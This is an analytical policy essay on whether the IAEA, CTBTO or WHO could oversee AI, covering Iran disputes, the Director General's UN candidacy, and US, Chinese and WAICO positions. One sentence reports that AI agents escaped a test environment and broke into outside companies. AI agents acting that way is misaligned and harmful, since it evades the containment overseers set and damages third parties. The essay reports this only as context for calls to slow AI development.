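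Iran also blames the agency for the attacks. A week after they began, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman told Grossi that he had made the agency "a partner to this unjust war of aggression", according to TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief* (2025). Iran International's *Iran says Grossi’s remarks paved way for US-Israeli attack* (2025) reported that the spokesman repeated the charge in October. Grossi replied that it was "absolutely absurd" to treat an IAEA report as a green light for an attack, according to The National (2025).

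The timing looks bad for the agency, but it is weak evidence that the resolution led to the attack. Strikes on this scale take far longer than a day to prepare, and Israel did not cite the resolution as its justification, according to Al Jazeera's *Why Iran conflict has raised new questions about IAEA’s credibility*. The resolution may still have made the attack easier to defend abroad.

### Accusations from several sides

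Politicization is the charge that an agency's findings or votes follow political alignment rather than the facts or its mandate. In a joint statement in September 2026, Russia, China and Iran argued that the IAEA's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council had no legal basis and risked "politicizing" a technical matter, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Press TV's *Russia slams IAEA board's 'disgraceful' resolution against Iran* (2026) reports that Russia's envoy called the resolution "disgraceful". Western governments have accused Iran of politicization too, saying in November 2024 that it was trying to politicize obligations that were not open to negotiation.

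Both sides in the war in Ukraine have also complained about the agency. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022, and IAEA experts have been stationed there since that September. They report explosions, drone attacks and power cuts but generally do not say who caused them. Russia wants the agency to blame Ukraine for attacks on the plant. Ukraine objects that the agency's neutrality means treating the occupier and the owner alike, and it protested in 2025 when a team of experts travelled to the plant through Russian-held territory. The Board has been less neutral than the staff. In September 2022 it voted 26 to 2 to call on Russia to end its actions at the plant, with Russia and China again voting against.

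China's main grievance is AUKUS, the 2021 pact under which the United States and Britain are to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The submarines' reactors use highly enriched uranium, which inspectors cannot easily check while a submarine is at sea. Australia's safeguards agreement lets it withdraw such material from normal inspection while the material powers a vessel, provided Australia and the agency agree on special arrangements. China says the three governments are pressing the agency's staff to approve a dangerous precedent and that all members should decide the matter. The Western allies reply that this is a technical question for Australia and the agency to settle.

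China wants less Board involvement and more patience with the inspected state on Iran, but on AUKUS it wants governments to take over a question from the technical staff. The United States has done roughly the reverse. Each prefers the procedure that suits it in the particular case, and would probably do the same in a dispute over data centres.

### Findings, votes and the use of both

The inspectors' findings are the best supported. Iran has never given a technically credible explanation for the uranium traces, and its own figures for past experiments left some material unaccounted for. The agency also said things that did not help Iran's enemies. Days before the first strikes, Grossi said he could not determine whether Iran's activities were peaceful, and days after, he said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

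In an older and stronger example, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, told the Security Council in March 2003 that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger were forgeries, and that inspectors had found no sign of a revived weapons programme. The United States was about to invade Iraq on the assumption that the programme had been revived. It later tried to deny ElBaradei a third term and failed.

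The choice of what to inspect is more open to influence. The agency has few means of finding secret sites itself and often relies on intelligence from its members. Israel publicly named one of the Iranian sites, Turquzabad, in 2018, and inspectors found uranium there the next year. The laboratory result was sound, but the lead came from a rival government. An AI inspectorate that relied on American intelligence would likewise look mainly for violations by China.

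Political alignment explains much more about the votes. Russia and China supported reporting Iran in 2006 and opposed it in 2026, when both had much closer ties with Iran and much worse relations with the West. The bombing of Iran in the meantime gave them a new argument, but their opposition began earlier.

The Western majority can also be suspected of favouring its allies. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched about a fifth of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. South Korea deserved milder treatment than Iran because the amount was tiny and it had cooperated with inspectors. But the Board probably would not have been so lenient with a country that lacked American protection.

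Members have politicised the agency's work mainly through how they use its findings. Israel's foreign ministry claimed that the June 2025 resolution confirmed a "systematic clandestine nuclear weapons programme". The Board had found that Iran failed to cooperate over undeclared material, which is a serious but different breach. Iran presented each resolution as a reason to expand enrichment.

So the charge is weak against the inspectors, stronger against the Board and strongest against individual governments. The inspectors still suffer the consequences, because a government that wants to keep them out can cite the Board's votes without disputing their measurements. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* warned that the strikes and Iran's criticism threatened the agency's effectiveness well beyond Iran.

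### The American walkout of 1982

The United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, or roughly €100 million a year, and also makes large voluntary contributions. It has suspended its participation only once, over a dispute somewhat like the present one.

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards. At the General Conference of September 1982, a narrow majority rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, which barred it from taking part. The American delegation walked out, and the United States then suspended its participation in the agency and withheld its funding. It returned early in 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

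The walkout lasted only months and did the agency no lasting damage. But the United States got what it wanted, and other members learned that voting against a close American ally could prompt a walkout. The vote took place in the General Conference, where Western countries are a small minority. American officials have been much more comfortable with the Board, and the United States has defended the slow 1999 procedure as the proper way to change the Board's composition.

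Paying a quarter of the budget would give the United States similar influence over an AI inspectorate inside the agency. If inspectors reported a violation by an American company, Washington could withhold its dues, threatening the agency's nuclear work as well as its AI work. China, the second-largest contributor, could do the same on a smaller scale. A separate budget for AI would not remove this threat entirely, because a government angry about AI inspections could still stop paying for nuclear ones.

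### A Director General running for another office

Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who has led the agency since 2019, spent 2026 campaigning to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General while staying in his post. To win, he needed nine votes in the Security Council and no veto. The five governments that could veto him all sit on the Board he serves, and they took opposite sides in the Iran dispute.

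Iran has used this against him. It claims to have documents showing that he passed secrets to Israel and courted Western governments to get the UN job, according to Fair Observer. These claims come from Iranian intelligence, which has an interest in discrediting him, and deserve little weight without independent evidence.

The Council's informal polls do not suggest that he has won over the permanent members. On 16 October, in the first poll to use coloured ballots to distinguish their votes, two of them voted to discourage his candidacy, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). The two other leading candidates each received two such votes as well.

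Grossi came second to Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica in the 20 November straw poll for UN secretary-general, according to leaked results (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 9th straw poll for next secretary-general*, 2026). But he received three votes against, apparently all from permanent members (Deccan Chronicle, *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll*, 2026). Every candidate in that poll faced at least two potential vetoes (Arete News, *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes*, 2026). Ten days later, leaked results showed he was no longer in the top three (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026).

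Nobody outside the Council knows which governments opposed him, because the ballots show only whether a permanent member cast them (Farge and Brunnstrom, 2026, *Ecuador's Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground*). If three permanent members opposed him, at least one must have been Russia or one of the three Western members, since China has only one vote. This falls far short of proving that he favoured either side.

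The conflict of interest is real even if Grossi never acted on it. A head of an AI inspectorate who hoped for promotion would have reason to avoid offending the United States or China, the two countries whose sites would matter most. An AI agreement could prevent this with a simple rule barring its chief inspector from seeking another international post while in office and for a few years afterwards.

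### Judging an AI power's computing sites

Before the strikes on Iran, Wasil (2024) drew much the same lesson about enforcement in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* He points out that the agency can inspect and report but cannot punish, so everything after a finding depends on the major powers. He gives the example of Syria, whose privileges the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended in 2021, but Russia blocked tougher action in the Security Council. He also notes that the United States left the 2015 Iran deal after only three years, even though the deal had secured inspections.

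Other IAEA cases support him. The Board reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, and North Korea later expelled the inspectors and built nuclear weapons. The Board reported Syria in 2011 for secretly building a reactor, which Israel had already destroyed, and the Council did nothing.

Wasil still thinks inspections are useful because they give governments information they can trust. He also thinks an agreement that held for some decades might give researchers enough time to make advanced AI safe. Iran offers him some support. For two decades after its secret programme came to light, inspectors kept track of its declared uranium, and Iran did not build a bomb. But enriching uranium takes large plants and years of work, which left time for diplomacy. A forbidden training run might finish before the Board could agree on a resolution.

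China would have good reason to reject the Board as a judge of its computing sites. It has lost six straight votes on Iran to a majority made up largely of American allies and partners. It could expect that majority to side with Washington in a dispute over a Chinese data centre, and it would have no veto until the case reached the UN Security Council. By then the Board's finding would be public, and the United States could use it to justify tighter controls on chip exports without the Council's approval.

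The United States would have less to fear from today's Board, but more of its sites would be open to judgement because it has most of the world's AI compute. It could not count on the European governments that vote with it on Iran, because they have their own disputes with American technology companies and some might welcome an inspection report that embarrassed one. American officials would also remember that they could not prevent the 1982 vote.

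Neither country would have to fear sanctions, since each could veto them. South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and other smaller AI powers would have no veto, and they could reasonably object to a system that punished them for breaches the two largest powers could commit freely. Many states already object, similarly, to the lighter inspections that nuclear-weapon states accept at home.

All of them would also notice that inspection did not protect Iran's sites from attack. The location of a large data centre is no secret, but a detailed inventory of its chips, cooling and power supply would help anyone planning to sabotage it. An AI power would want strict limits on what inspectors recorded and who could see it, and probably a promise from the other parties not to attack inspected sites.

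The IAEA's staff would be easier to accept than its Board. Inspectors could take the measurements an AI agreement required and report to the governments that had signed it, as they already do under some separate nuclear agreements. The United States and China might each tolerate that from an agency they both know well. But neither has much reason to let the Board's 35 governments, chosen largely for their nuclear industries, vote on whether it has broken the rules.

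## What the United States would accept

American objections to an AI inspectorate go well beyond the make-up of the IAEA's Board. Since September 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has rejected global governance of AI in principle. But it has stayed in the IAEA and the CTBTO and signs voluntary AI agreements that follow its lead, so it might still tolerate a small role for an existing agency.

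### The declared position

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to all governments. Neither can make rules. The United States let the resolution creating them pass by consensus, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington research centre.

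The American position hardened within a month. On 24 September Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The United States stayed away when the Dialogue opened the next day.

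CSIS attributes this policy largely to competition with China. The administration expects international rules to slow American companies and give Beijing a say over them, and it would rather set standards by spreading American technology abroad. It also doubts the large-scale dangers that would justify inspections, and Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". But the policy is fairly new, and a later president could change it again. During Trump's first term the United States endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and under Joe Biden it led a UN resolution on AI.

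In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the scientific panel's members and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, The Republic reported. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The IAEA and the CTBTO do security work, so part of this objection would not apply to them, but neither has a mandate for AI.

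The same month, Kratsios (2026) repeated in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that "we totally reject global governance of AI". In his view, the world abandoned nuclear power for decades although it could have brought abundance, and he warned against letting the same happen to AI. Given that view, he is unlikely to find the slogan "an IAEA for AI" attractive.

Other officials have been a little more open to international cooperation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration promised to "vigorously advocate for international AI governance approaches that promote innovation", as CyberScoop noted. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure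 and deepfakes. He added that the White House had not decided how to proceed, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Incident alerts would fit the coordination he described better than inspections would.

The United States attended the Dialogue's first full session in Geneva in July 2026, but only at working level. An adviser from Kratsios's office spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). In the autumn Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although the White House had just taken steps towards an AI incident hotline with Beijing.

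### The 66 organizations

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organizations, 31 of them in the UN system. The list, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), does not include the IAEA or the CTBTO. The WHO is also absent, but only because Trump had ordered the US to leave it a year earlier.

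Several of the organisations Trump withdrew from are relevant to the AI debate. António Guterres had suggested one of them, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, as a model for AI. Another, the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination, had studied what AI governance could learn from the IAEA. Trump also left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cyber defences and has no binding powers. Keeping an AI function voluntary and technical would therefore not guarantee American participation.

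Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the 66 organisations the United States chose to leave as redundant, wasteful, badly run, captured by hostile interests or a threat to American sovereignty, according to Brussels Signal's *US leaves 66 anti-American, useless or wasteful international organisations* (2026). The memorandum gives no reasons for staying in an agency. Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) reports that the administration wants the UN to return to its core mission of peace and security, which helps explain why the United States stayed in the IAEA and the CTBTO.

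The United States may have stayed in the IAEA and the CTBTO because they supply information about rivals that it would struggle to collect by itself, and require little of it at home. The IAEA measured Iran's uranium, and the CTBTO has stations in China. Their security work alone doesn't explain the decision, since the president also left the UN Register of Conventional Arms and the Global Counterterrorism Forum. American officials would probably judge an AI function the same way, welcoming readings from Chinese data centres but being much less willing to accept inspectors in Texas.

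Even these two agencies cannot count on the United States staying. The memorandum notes that Trump's review of other organizations "remains ongoing".

### What Washington does sign

The United States chaired the G20, a group of large economies, in 2026. In a statement issued in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September, the G20's technology ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" while leaving room for international discussions. They favoured applying existing rules for each sector and adding new regulation only for problems those rules cannot address. Cooperation on skills and the sharing of supply chain data would be voluntary. The ministers gave no international agency authority over AI.

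Every G20 member supported the principles, including China and Russia, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, overstates the rivalry by presenting the statement as the beginning of an American answer to WAICO, the AI organization founded in Shanghai in July. China signed the statement too, and signing was easy because the statement is not binding.

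To prevent shortages, the ministers want better access to "non-sensitive data on global production capacity" so that governments can assess risks and follow disruptions as they happen. This could also help shared monitoring, because a host would need some of the same data to count AI chips. The United States has thus accepted voluntary disclosure about factories in principle, though probably not figures detailed enough to trace individual chips.

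The United States has gone further with a smaller group. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a non-binding partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. By July 2026 it had 24 signatories, and Taiwan had endorsed its principles in a separate statement, which avoids Taiwan's membership problem in UN agencies. Tanner and colleagues describe a plan for a platform to record the origin of chips and other goods and speed up their shipment, starting with a trial in Panama. Such records might help an AI inspectorate follow chips across borders, but they would belong to an American-led partnership that excludes China, and the United States has no obvious reason to share them with an inspectorate in Vienna.

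The government also asks little of AI companies at home. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release and rules out mandatory licensing. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Since the administration declines to compel its own developers, it is very unlikely to let an international agency compel them.

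### The Senate, the president and the budget

Even a more willing president would need two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, the strongest commitment the United States could make. No party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs votes from both parties. In December 2010 the Senate approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26. Two years later it rejected a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, with 61 in favour and 38 against, even though supporters argued that American law already met its standards. An AI treaty with foreign inspectors would be much harder to defend than that convention.

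Congress can also approve an international agreement by passing an ordinary law, as it did when the United States joined the WHO in 1948. This takes a majority in each house, though in practice usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Or the president can make an executive agreement without a vote. That would be the quickest way to set up an alert channel, but it has two weaknesses:

- **It may not bind companies.** A president who promised to report every serious AI incident would generally need a new law to make developers disclose them. The same goes for letting foreign inspectors into a private data centre against the owner's wishes. If the agreement limited military AI significantly, an arms control law from 1961 might require Congress to approve it as well.
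- **The next president can end it.** Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement on his own authority in 2016. Trump left it, Biden rejoined it and Trump left again.

Senate approval doesn't fully protect a treaty from a later president's decision to withdraw. The Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992, and it is on Trump's list of 66 international organizations and treaties to leave. Other governments should therefore rely on any American promise on AI for only one presidency at a time, unless Congress has also written it into domestic law.

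Congress also controls the money, but only in part. It usually approves lump sums for international organizations, and the executive branch decides how much each receives, so the administration can withhold money from an agency that Congress supports. The United States paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget in 2025, according to CGTN, which cited a UN spokesman. By the end of April 2026 it owed the UN about $2.0 billion for that budget and $2.2 billion for peacekeeping. The State Department reportedly told Congress in July that it intended to pay $725 million, about a sixth of the total.

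Lawmakers also attach conditions to funding. The 2026 spending act withholds 10% of the funding for certain UN bodies until the Secretary of State reports progress on matters such as audits, whistleblowers and bias against Israel. It also calls for agreements giving American auditors timely access to the financial data of each organization that receives money. By June no UN body had concluded such an agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service. An organization hosting AI oversight could expect similar demands, and China might well object if American auditors could see the host's accounts but Chinese auditors could not.

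The United States could also stop funding an agency that hosts AI oversight for reasons unrelated to AI. Under laws from the early 1990s, it must stop paying any UN agency that admits Palestine as a full member state. It stopped funding UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, for this reason in 2011.

### The nuclear inspection terms

The United States already lets the IAEA inspect nuclear sites on its territory, on terms that American negotiators would probably take as a starting point for AI. The NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. In the 1960s West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not their American competitors. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with "direct national security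 significance". The resulting agreement took effect in 1980. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and China also made voluntary offers.

Under the American agreement, the government gives the IAEA a list of eligible civilian sites, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The government can add or remove sites. The IAEA has little reason to use its scarce inspectors in a country that openly has nuclear weapons, so it picks only a few sites. At times it has regularly inspected just one, a plutonium store in South Carolina. A later agreement, in force since 2009, gives the agency more information and access but lets the United States withhold anything associated with national security.

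The same terms would work less well for AI:

| Term | Nuclear inspections | Likely result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The government lists eligible sites | The list covers civilian plants | The list might cover only data centres without sensitive customers |
| The agency chooses from the list | It inspects a small sample | It could count chips at chosen sites but not follow them to unlisted ones |
| The government can remove a site | Large plants rarely change purpose | A site could leave the list just before a sensitive training run |
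| National security is exempt | Weapons work has its own plants | Most advanced training might be exempt |

The exemption would do the most damage. Nuclear weapons plants and power reactors are separate buildings, but a single data centre, or even a single model, can serve both a bank and an intelligence agency on the same day. The order of June 2026 sets up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and gives the National Security Agency a leading role in the early access scheme. The government therefore already treats the most advanced models as a security matter, and those are the ones an inspectorate would most want to check.

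Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. If each country exempted half of its compute, 41% of the world's total would be off limits to inspectors. Even full access to the remaining 59% would be far too little to establish that neither country was carrying out a forbidden training run.

A voluntary offer could still serve Johnson's original purpose. South Korea or the United Arab Emirates might accept inspections more readily if American companies faced some too. The offer would also let inspectors practise in real data centres and learn which measurements reveal trade secrets.

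The United States has accepted stricter inspections of private industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention. International inspectors regularly visit American chemical plants, and the US government can seek a search warrant if an owner refuses entry. But a 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and inspectors may not send samples abroad for analysis. A similar rule for AI might require inspectors to keep all logs and chip readings in the United States and analyse them there.

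The United States has accepted more inspection when a rival gave it equal access. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia to each carry out up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces, although none took place after March 2020. American and Russian officials carried out these inspections without the IAEA. The precedent suggests that the United States might open sensitive AI sites in return for access to Chinese ones, but also that it might prefer to send its own inspectors.

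### Views outside the administration

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the government's help to build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories, 1,324 by Willison's (2026) count, asked the US government to "support an international effort". One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, had also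 signed OpenAI's 2023 call for a new organization like the IAEA.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, turned the request into recommendations. It wants the United States to use direct talks with China to draft guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants national AI institutes to work together on the technical side. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It would therefore be a more natural source of American incident reports than any agency in Vienna or Geneva.

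*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei models the evaluators on bank supervisors, who work inside the bank, and suggests private groups such as METR for the task. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, adds principles for American legislation, including risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to keep export controls on China.

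Neither Amodei's three steps nor the Institute for Progress's recommendations on international cooperation give a role to the IAEA, the CTBTO or the WHO. Both call for verification, but by governments, national institutes or private evaluators. Even their domestic proposals lack a majority. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for Amodei's plan outside his own company.

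Congress is split over both the UN and AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members want to pay UN dues in full, partly because they fear that China will fill any gap. Others support the withdrawals, and some question whether the United States should take part in any UN body. On AI, *AI's economic reckoning*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a Democratic party divided between those who want to freeze data centre construction and those who want to build faster than China. Many senior Democrats preferred to wait until the next Congress, which meets in January 2027, to publish a bill on advanced AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal already want mandatory testing, and in 2025 they proposed giving the job to the US Department of Energy.

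No strong constituency in the United States supports giving AI work to the existing agencies. A president who wanted to use one would have to build that support, probably by showing that what the United States would learn about China would outweigh the burden on American companies.

### The prospects of each agency

**The IAEA** is the most acceptable of the three. American officials know it well and rely on its findings about Iran. Under Trump, the United States might at most let it run a database of public information on AI, and officials who want the agency to concentrate on nuclear work could resist even that. A later administration might offer some commercial data centres for inspection on the same terms as nuclear facilities, if China did the same and the IAEA's Board had no say.

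**The CTBTO** is a less likely host, although its work might be less objectionable to Washington. It leaves governments to judge its readings, which suits a country that does not want an international body ruling on its conduct. American politicians have also separated the monitoring stations from the test ban treaty. In 2017 Republicans in Congress introduced a bill to stop funding the commission but keep paying for the monitoring network. A future president could make a similar distinction to defend a contract for shared AI monitoring. But the present administration opposes the treaty at the UN and has little reason to give the commission a second purpose.

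The United States would not accept **the WHO** as a host until at least January 2029. The administration would not send it confidential reports about American AI companies, and could pursue Helberg's aim of coordinating on real harms through a direct channel to other governments. A Democratic president might rejoin the WHO for public health reasons, but adding AI oversight to its work would give opponents in Congress another reason to block American funding.

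## What China, Russia and the other AI powers would accept

China's public position is that the UN should lead on AI governance, which is nearly the opposite of Washington's view. China backed the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue a month before the General Assembly created them. But in July 2026 it also founded its own AI organization, WAICO, outside the UN. Its main policy documents on AI governance do not mention foreign inspectors in data centres.

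### The UN as "main channel"

China's policy dates from October 2023, when President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative. Its text, on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports discussions within the UN about an international institution to govern AI. The ministry's longer *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, released in July 2025, called on governments to "take the U.N. as the main channel" while respecting national sovereignty.

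The tenth of the plan's 13 points is the most relevant to a possible host. It calls for risk assessments, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats and an emergency response to them. Incident alerts would fit that description well, but inspections would not. The plan gives no role to the IAEA, the CTBTO or the WHO. The only UN agency it names is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), for technical standards.

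China has been active in both the General Assembly and the ITU. In 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution that linked AI to development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also lead a group of 80 countries and UN entities that promotes AI skills in poorer countries, according to *China’s Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026). At the ITU, a Chinese state-backed academy leads the work on a shared system for testing AI models, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The system builds on an ITU standard from March 2025.

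China has given up little in any of this. Assembly resolutions and ITU standards do not bind it, and the testing work gives Chinese engineers a say in how everyone's models are judged. A UN body that could demand records from Chinese developers would be a harder test of what China would accept, and China has not proposed one.

### The WAICO agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

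SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards policy, lists all 37 members of WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). They include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no member of the G7 or the European Union. South Korea, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are also missing. The 37 have about 40% of the world's people but probably not much more of its AI compute than the 10% China has alone. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a Chinese official as saying that Beijing wants to expand the membership greatly, mostly in the Global South.

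According to a commentary by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the agreement gives WAICO four broad purposes: to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries with and without the technology, and address risks together. To do this, WAICO will match members that need AI with members that can supply it, run training, encourage open-source work and coordinate rules and standards. Article 3 limits it to civilian AI. Its listed functions do not include inspecting sites, checking whether members follow the rules or punishing those that do not.

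Any state can join if the Council, in which all members sit, approves its application. The Council can also admit non-member states and other international organizations as observers, so the United States or the IAEA could attend without joining. A member can leave on a year's notice.

WAICO's Council needs two thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide, and China has no veto. With all 37 signatories as full members, 25 would make a quorum and 17 votes could carry a decision. The numbers could be far smaller at first, because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that WAICO might then amount to a bilateral arrangement. But the low threshold also prevents a few states from blocking the agreement's entry into force, as they have with the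 test ban treaty.

WAICO's funding rules would be a poor fit for an inspectorate. Members pay dues on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, but companies and individuals may also contribute if the Council agrees and the money does not distort WAICO's work. A Chinese developer could therefore help fund the organization that coordinates rules for the developer's own products.

At least one Chinese scholar, Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University, wants a much stronger WAICO. His *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), published eight days after the signing, proposes an organization that could monitor compliance and enforce binding standards. He based the idea partly on IAEA safeguards and suggested starting with a general treaty and adding stricter protocols as governments became ready. The article shows that a Chinese academic can argue openly for international checks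 on AI, but there is no sign that his government agrees.

### Rival or supplement to the UN

China presents WAICO as a supplement to the UN. One of its functions under Article 3 is to promote "convergence" with the UN's work on AI, and SESEC lists support for the UN among its three priorities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua, a state news agency, had good reason to pick his warmest words, but his attendance alone gave WAICO some UN approval. Basu, who is critical of China's aims, also expected WAICO to complement China's work at the UN. Two months before the signing, Basu predicted that China would use WAICO to agree on positions with its partners and then promote them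 at the UN.

Others see WAICO as a competitor. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, one of three experts in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, argues that Beijing is building parallel institutions to make state control of information look normal. He thinks WAICO could succeed without replacing the UN, by training officials and spreading standards that its members would then defend elsewhere. Veronika Blablová, a CEIAS researcher, is more sceptical. On the evidence so far, she thinks WAICO mostly brings together projects that China already ran with individual countries.

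Basu and Caster both worry that China will spread authoritarian norms, and they predict similar behaviour from it. They differ mainly in whether they describe WAICO as a complement to China's work at the UN or as a parallel institution. Either way, if governments settle their position in Shanghai before a UN meeting, China will have more influence at the meeting and the UN will have less to decide. The strongest evidence for rivalry is that China wanted the UN to discuss creating an AI institution in 2023, then created one three years later without waiting for the UN.

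China's wording has also changed a little. The Foreign Ministry's summary of Xi's July speech referred to the UN's "important role", which is weaker than "main channel". The change may mean nothing, because TNW's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reports that a senior economic official still supported UN leadership on AI only a month earlier.

WAICO does not compete with the IAEA for inspections because it has no inspectors and no power to send any. It might try to collect incident reports, which would fit its coordinating role, but American developers would be at least as reluctant to report to Shanghai as to Geneva. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) noted in mid-August that little was yet known about how WAICO would work.

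### China's likely terms

China does not appear to have said whether it would agree to give AI work to the IAEA, the CTBTO or the WHO, so its terms have to be inferred from its behaviour in those agencies and in earlier negotiations.

The test ban talks of 1996 are the most useful guide to China's views on inspections. China wanted each on-site inspection to need approval from two thirds of the treaty's Executive Council, or 34 of its 51 members. The United States wanted inspections to be easier to start, and the two countries settled on 30 votes, four more than a simple majority. China also objected to inspection requests based on satellites and other national intelligence, in which the United States had a large lead. It eventually accepted such requests as long as the information was lawfully gathered. So China agreed to inspections on its own territory once they were hard enough to trigger,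 although it never ratified the treaty.

China's record at the IAEA is similar. It opened some civilian nuclear sites to the agency under a voluntary offer. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring into force an agreement allowing a version of the agency's newer, more intrusive checks. But it voted against all six recent resolutions on Iran. China seems to object less to inspectors than to a Western-led majority deciding what their findings mean.

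China would therefore probably want to be able to block a finding against itself, through a veto, a consensus rule or a high voting threshold. It needs that protection less in WAICO and the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission, which have similar two-thirds rules. China could lose a vote in the Commission and, in theory, in WAICO, but losing would do it little harm because neither body can accuse it of breaking a promise.

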